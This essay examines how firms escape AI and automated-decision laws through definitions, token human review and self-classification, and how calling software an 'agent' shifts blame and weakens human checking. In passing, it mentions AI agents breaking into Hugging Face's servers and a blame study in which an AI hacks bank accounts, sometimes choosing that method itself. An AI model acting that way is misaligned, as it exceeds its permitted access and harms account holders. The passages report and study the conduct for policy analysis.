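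The motor vehicles department's case looks less innocent. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that the department exempted its facial recognition system from its own AI review, although the state's guidelines clearly counted such systems as AI. The department may have been trying to avoid the work, or it may have failed to read the guidelines. Either way, the system went unreviewed despite a clear enough definition because the department made the decision itself. New York City has a similar weakness because it relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026).

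Wright and colleagues would take much of this choice away from the user. They suggest that a hiring law should cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, however the vendor built it and whatever the employer says about its use. This would cover both the hand-written points table and the adjusted percentage. Under the present rules, an employer can avoid the law by relying less on the software, and some lawmakers may want to encourage that. The proposal would remove this incentive, as Wright and colleagues acknowledge. It still seems better, because an inspector can see whether a product produces a ranking but can't easily see how much thought a recruiter gave it.

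### Human review as a way out of the GDPR

European firms have had a comparable exit for longer, because involving a person can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), the computer scientist Reuben Binns and the legal scholar Michael Veale examined why this is hard to police when a process has several stages. A firm may review most cases properly and leave the rest to software, as with the 57 job applicants whose files no recruiter opened. Software at an early stage can also leave the reviewer with little to decide. If a program places a borrower in a group that the bank offers only expensive loans, a loan officer can't offer a cheaper one, however carefully they study the file. Binns and Veale also asked whether a decision has a "significant" effect if it could have hurt someone but didn't. For example, a program may approve 95% of benefit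 claims without human review and send the rest to caseworkers, but the claimants it approves have no reason to object.

They doubted that courts would find one clear and fair reading for all such processes. The SCHUFA judgment has since answered part of the question, for scores produced at an early stage.

In two rulings in April 2023, Amsterdam's court of appeal examined the human role in ride-hailing companies' decisions about drivers. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. It said that members of a risk team in Kraków had investigated them, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal judges found that Uber hadn't adequately shown what those employees had done or what they were qualified to judge, and concluded that their involvement was little more than symbolic. In the case against Ola, the court treated fraud scores, earnings profiles and automatic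 deductions from drivers' pay as automated decisions.

The Uber ruling is strong evidence that a firm's description of human review can be wrong. The court didn't find that Uber had set up the team to escape Article 22, so the ruling doesn't prove arbitrage. A company might employ such a team to reduce mistakes and then give it too little time or information. The drivers had to go through two courts before anyone tested Uber's claim of human review, and most people who lose an account won't do that.

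Even a reviewer who tries hard may not correct the software's mistakes. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He found that people are generally bad at this oversight. They follow poor advice, and when they overrule the software, they often do so in the wrong cases. In earlier experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, online participants who saw an algorithm's predictions about criminal defendants made less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone, and couldn't reliably judge when it was wrong. These participants weren't judges or loan officers, so the size of the effect may differ for professionals.

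Green's larger worry is that weak oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. He proposes that before an agency starts using an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. A regulator could apply the same idea to a private lender by putting 50 fictitious applications with obviously wrong scores into a loan officer's queue. The officer would be a safeguard if they corrected 45 of the scores but not if they corrected only five, regardless of the lender's written procedure.

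### Suppliers that classify their own systems

The EU's AI Act lets providers make a similar judgement about their own products. An AI system used in a listed field such as hiring or credit is normally high-risk. Under Article 6(3), the provider can decide that it isn't if the system poses no significant risk and does one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
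- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- spotting where decisions depart from an earlier pattern, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing material for someone else's assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so it doesn't cover software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. It is less clear whether the exemption covers products such as a program that summarises application letters. The provider could call this preparation, which raises the same problem as Colorado's exemption for summaries.

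A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must write down its reasons before selling the system and show them to regulators who ask. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires it to enter the system in an EU database. New York requires neither. A similar database there would have answered one of Wright and colleagues' main questions, because outsiders could at least have seen which firms claimed to be exempt. If a regulator disagrees with the classification, the provider must make the system comply with the high-risk rules, and it faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid them. That purpose may be hard to prove if the reasons on file look plausible.

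Many classifications under the EU's AI Act are uncertain. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under drafts of the Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and couldn't decide about the other 40%.

| If firms resolve every doubtful case | Share of the 106 systems that are high-risk |
|---|---|
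| in their own favour | 18% |
| cautiously | 58% |

Both rows are compatible with complete honesty. If European regulators find that firms declared only a fifth of such systems high-risk, that alone won't show that anyone cheated. The study is a limited guide to the present Act because it came before the final wording of Article 6(3) and its sample doesn't represent all the AI in Europe. Still, the institute had less reason than a supplier to want a particular answer, and it couldn't reach an answer for two systems in five.

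### AI for investors, ordinary software for inspectors

Companies often have reason to exaggerate technology they would play down to a regulator. In March 2024 the SEC settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had told clients and the public that it used machine learning on client data to choose investments, but it had not done so. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

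A year later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any website. They alleged that contractors, many of them in the Philippines, had been placing the orders by hand. If that is right, investors paid for an AI agent whose work was mostly done by people. A law about AI agents wouldn't have covered the purchases those people made, even though the company said it used AI.

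These cases prove that some firms misuse the label, but not that any firm has claimed AI to its investors and denied it to a regulator, although the incentives to do so are obvious. In the closest example from New York, described by Wright and colleagues, an employer posted a bias audit of its hiring tool with a long disclaimer giving its opinion that the tool wasn't covered. This isn't an example of evasion, because the employer published more than it thought it had to.

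A mismatch between marketing and legal paperwork isn't always dishonest. A vendor might advertise that its AI finds the best candidates while an employer tells the city that the score counts for only 30% of its decision. Both statements can be true, because the city's definition depends on how the employer uses the score. An inspector should treat the advertisement as a reason to ask for the employer's records, not as a substitute for them.

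### Which exits make anyone safer

Firms can avoid each trigger by making a different change. The table lists the four most obvious ways to do this. Each can be a real improvement or an empty one, and the two can look the same on paper.

| Exit | Trigger it avoids | Reduces the risk if | Only moves the product if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the learning | AI | people write new rules and can justify each one | the firm copies a trained model's scores into a table |
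| Add a reviewer | Automated decisions | the reviewer has time to read the file and catches errors | the reviewer signs whatever the software recommends |
| Require approval at each step | Agents | the person approving can recognise and stop a harmful action | a clerk clicks "approve" all day |
| Rewrite the use policy | Laws that depend on intended use | the developer detects and blocks the forbidden use | customers carry on as before |

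Removing machine learning from a system reduces the risks that come from learning, such as picking up prejudices from past decisions, but not the harm from a harsh rule that people wrote. Copying a model's weights into a spreadsheet probably wouldn't avoid New York's law, which covers processes "derived from" machine learning, and the same is true of the EU's definition.

Adding a reviewer has the widest range of results, because it can turn an automatic refusal into a considered decision or change only the firm's legal position. Colorado's presumption makes a token review harder to defend, but neither Colorado nor California measures whether reviewers catch mistakes.

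Requiring approval at each step can make oversight worse. Suppose the lender's AI agent handles 2,000 loan files a day and takes four actions on each. To fall outside a law about agents, the lender has four clerks approve all 8,000 actions. In a seven-hour day, they have less than 13 seconds for each approval. If they reviewed only the 400 refusals and deletions, they could spend about four minutes on each. This would be much safer, but the law would still apply because the agent would take most actions without approval. A legislature that covers agents should therefore offer firms a way to comply without approving every action. It could keep the agent within the law but reduce the duties of a firm that puts its reviewers where mistakes are hardest to undo.

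The American bank guidance SR 26-2 exempts agentic AI, which gives banks a reason to add autonomy to their software, or at least to claim it. Compute thresholds similarly give developers a reason to use distillation. Neither step makes the software less dangerous, and adding autonomy may make it more dangerous.

Rewriting the use policy is the cheapest response to a definition, and it usually achieves the least. A developer can forbid customers to use its chatbot for hiring, as Colorado's exemption for chatbots encourages, without checking whether they do so anyway. The EU's AI Act partly closes this loophole by giving the provider's duties to a customer who puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use. But that customer may be a small employer that has never seen the training data and can't change the model.

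## Experiments and surveys on calling software an agent or AI

The words a company uses for its software can also affect people who have no reason to stretch a definition, such as a juror who hears about a chatbot's mistake or a manager who checks its work. Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) argues that the usual vocabulary distorts people's understanding, misdirects their concern and derails the law. One of Sinha's examples is the phrase "rogue agency", used for AI agents that got into the servers of the company Hugging Face. The linguist Emily Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the term in its title to a 1950s funding proposal and calls it marketing that lumps unrelated technologies together. Critics of this vocabulary often argue that people who think of software as an agent will blame it instead of the company behind it.

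In *A Pragmatic Approach to the Intentional Stance*, Papagni and Koeszegi (2021) argue that treating complex machines as if they had intentions is the only workable way for people without technical training to understand and predict them. They consider this ethical as long as users know beforehand what they are dealing with.

Calling software an agent protects a company only if it makes people blame the software more, takes that blame off the company rather than off somebody else, and lets the company pay less or take less care. Papagni and Koeszegi's view requires that people predict software's behavior better when they think about its goals. Experiments have tested only some of these conditions.

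### What researchers and policymakers mean by AI

Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, surveyed 98 AI researchers, then another 86, and read 40 policy documents from governments, companies and non-profit groups. They sorted definitions of AI by whether the definition compared software with humans or with an ideal, such as reasoning correctly or achieving a specified goal. In the second survey, 65% preferred a definition based on an ideal. Only 18 people in the first survey wrote a definition, and 13 of them chose one based on an ideal. Fifteen of the policy documents offered no definition, and 57% of the definitions in the others compared AI with humans.

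Of the two, an ideal definition is closer to the intentional stance, since it often describes software as acting well towards a goal. The researchers preferred it, but it isn't easy to apply. They mostly agreed that Siri was AI and binoculars weren't, but only 60% counted the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as AI.

Krafft and colleagues worry that comparing AI with humans draws attention to future machines and away from software already in use. In earlier research they cite, city employees did not regard number-plate readers as AI, but 80% of the researchers in Krafft and colleagues' own survey did. An official who shared the employees' view could in good faith leave a plate reader out of an AI inventory. But the surveys only compare different groups' answers, so they can't show that the wording of policy documents caused the difference. Osmond and Jego's complaint that official texts attribute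 human faculties to software also concerns the wording, not its effects.

### The same software under ten names

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, varied only the term for the software. In their first experiment, 397 people, mostly in Britain, each answered questions about one of ten terms. They thought "artificial intelligence" sounded more complex than "automated system" and more humanlike than most of the other terms. But the term made no significant difference to how well they thought the software would do 13 tasks compared with a human.

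In the second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. Either a human manager or software under one of six names assigned Chris a maintenance job or evaluated his calls with customers. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the software ranged as follows:

| Task | Least trusted term | Most trusted term |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Chris's calls | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| Assigning maintenance work | 4.60 | 5.28 |

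Participants trusted the software that assigned Chris's work more than the software that evaluated him, whatever either was called. The task mattered more than the term, and the ranking of terms depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" ranked highest for evaluation and lowest for assignment. An employer who must tell staff about evaluation software might therefore choose that phrase over "AI" to make the software sound fairer. Langer and colleagues didn't measure whether the phrase would make people less likely to challenge a decision. They also told participants almost nothing else about the software, which probably made the name matter more.

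Inie, Druga and Bender (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, compared humanlike product descriptions with plainer ones. Overall, people were no more likely to trust products described in humanlike terms, and the kind of product seemed to matter more. This weakens the idea that humanlike language reliably increases trust, but the study did not measure whom people would blame when a product failed.

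### Where the blame goes

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) took up the philosopher David Watson's worry that treating AI as humanlike could "undermine our ability to hold powerful individuals and groups accountable". About 320 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, read about the making of a picture. One version described the AI as an artist's tool, and the other as an artist that acted independently. The picture then either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and drew a fine. Participants rated everyone's responsibility and divided the $400,000 reward or fine among the people involved.

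The agent version raised the AI's share of responsibility and lowered the artist's, as Watson would expect. But it also raised the share of the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and the shares of money changed in the same way. If that pattern held for lending, calling the software an agent might help the lender, which uses it, at the expense of the developer. Epstein and colleagues point out that their agent version changed both the language and what the AI appeared to do, so they can't tell which caused the shift.

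Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, came closer to isolating the effect of grammar. They had 122 American students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error", while in the other a recommendation "was generated by" it. Petersen and Almor conclude that the agent wording led students to hold the company less responsible, and warn that such wording can help companies escape blame.

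The raw figures give little support to that warning. On a 100-point scale, the company averaged 72 under the agent wording and 69 under the tool wording, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one the warning predicts. The effect appears only in a statistical model that also accounts for how much experience of AI the students reported, and most reported very little. The versions also differed in more than grammar, since only the tool version opened with the company creating the program. A larger study would have to find the same effect before a legislature relied on it.

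*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) reports a correlation that gives the critics some support. People who saw more of a mind in an AI assigned it more responsibility and the company less. But on average they assigned the AI only about 8% of the responsibility, compared with 40% for the programmer and 35% for the company. The correlation may also arise because people who already want to blame the AI are readier to see a mind in it.

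Blame seems to depend much more on what the software does than on what people call it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told roughly 160 British and American participants that an AI had hacked bank accounts to get money. They varied who had chosen to do this and asked participants to rate blame from 0 to 100.

| Who decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
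|---|---|---|
| The user asked for money and ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The large shift came when the AI chose the method. Letting it also choose its own goal made almost no further difference, although this is what worries people most about software agents.

When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests, participants judged the developer to be about as much a cause as the AI. The user's ratings fell, while the AI's hardly changed. So the AI's autonomy did not stop participants from seeing the developer as a cause, at least when they knew about the skipped tests, which an injured customer would usually have to discover.

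In another version, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. This more technical description, of the kind critics of humanlike language often prefer, reduced the human's blame even more, perhaps because it gave participants more things to blame.

### Mock jurors divide the damages

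In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 American adults act as jurors in two cases each, drawn from four that included a faked kidnapping and a loss of business data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI isn't a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three.

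Of the jurors who passed a comprehension check, 36% blamed the AI in at least one case. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three of them first divided the blame the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows what they did with the AI's 15%. The last two columns assume damages of $100,000, with the victim losing their own share and each defendant paying only theirs.

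| Juror's approach | Victim | Deployer | User | Deployer pays | Victim can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Scaled everyone up | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

In 71 of the 97 responses that had assigned blame to the AI, some of its share moved to the victim, the user or both. Simple scaling explains many of these shifts, but after allowing for it, 26 of 95 responses still moved extra fault to the victim or user. The figure of 71 is the relevant one if a deployer should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, which is close to the proposals by Sartor and by Gervais and Nay.

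This is the best evidence that blaming software can save a company money, but it isn't evidence about the word "agent", because every juror read the same wording. Jurors who saw more capacity for planning and self-control in the AI products they use themselves were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the case (a correlation of 0.12, which could be chance). The jurors also never heard a rule that the deployer must answer for its AI. Such an instruction might stop blame from shifting from the deployer to the software, whatever anyone calls the software.

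Nguyen and colleagues suggest another remedy, letting a victim collect the user's share of the damages from a careless deployer. This would help when the user can't pay, but not when jurors have shifted fault to the victim.

### Whether the language helps people supervise

To support Papagni and Koeszegi, an experiment would have to show that thinking about goals improves people's predictions. The best-known measure of the intentional stance towards robots doesn't test this. For *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi and colleagues (2019) showed 106 people 34 short photo sequences of iCub, a humanoid robot. For each sequence, people moved a slider between a description of the robot's mental states and a mechanical description. Answers were fairly consistent across the sequences, whether iCub was alone or with others, and education made no difference. The slider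 measures which description a person prefers, and neither end is the correct answer.

A follow-up, *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (2021), cites research linking the attribution of mental states to robots with greater trust in them. Such trust could be a drawback in a supervisor. In January 2026, researchers from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG ran a related trial, registered with the AEA RCT Registry as *AI Framing and Review Behavior*. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals checked the same document, which contained deliberate errors. The researchers told some participants that it came from a human employee, others that it came from an AI tool, and others that it came from a named AI "employee".

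Managers found fewer errors in work they thought an AI employee had written. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) puts the drop at 18%, and reports that managers' sense of their own accountability fell by 9 percentage points while the accountability they assigned to the AI rose by 8. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports a 16% drop compared with work attributed to an AI tool, and describes a company where people ask why "Kevin", its AI agent, made a mistake. The effect appeared among managers whose organisations already put AI agents on their organisation charts, just under a quarter of the sample, and there was little sign of it among the rest. Those organisations may differ in other ways, so the charts may not be the cause.

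These managers knew they were checking an AI's work, which is the condition Papagni and Koeszegi set, and some still checked it less well. But "employee" suggests a colleague with responsibilities of their own, as well as goals. A manager could avoid that word and still use the software's goals to predict what it will do.

A fairer test would show people the first half of the record of the lender's agent trying to obtain a payslip. The experimenters would tell one group the agent's goal and the other its instructions and permissions, then count how often each group correctly predicted its next action. None of these studies did that, so Papagni and Koeszegi's main claim is still an inference from other research rather than an experimental result.

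### From a rating to a verdict

Almost all of this evidence consists of ratings of short invented stories. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors worked alone online, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), which used a single fictional legal decision, warns against applying its results directly to legal professionals. Judges also have to give reasons and follow rules. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a survey of passengers would not have bound it to decide otherwise.

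The managers' experiment comes closest to real conduct because it counted the errors people found, but it didn't measure whether their companies followed any law. None of these studies varied the wording of a statute. Researchers could give compliance officers the same product and one of three laws, covering agents, AI systems or automated decisions, and ask whether the law applies and what they would do about it. Differences in the answers of officers who read the same law would show how unclear its definition was.
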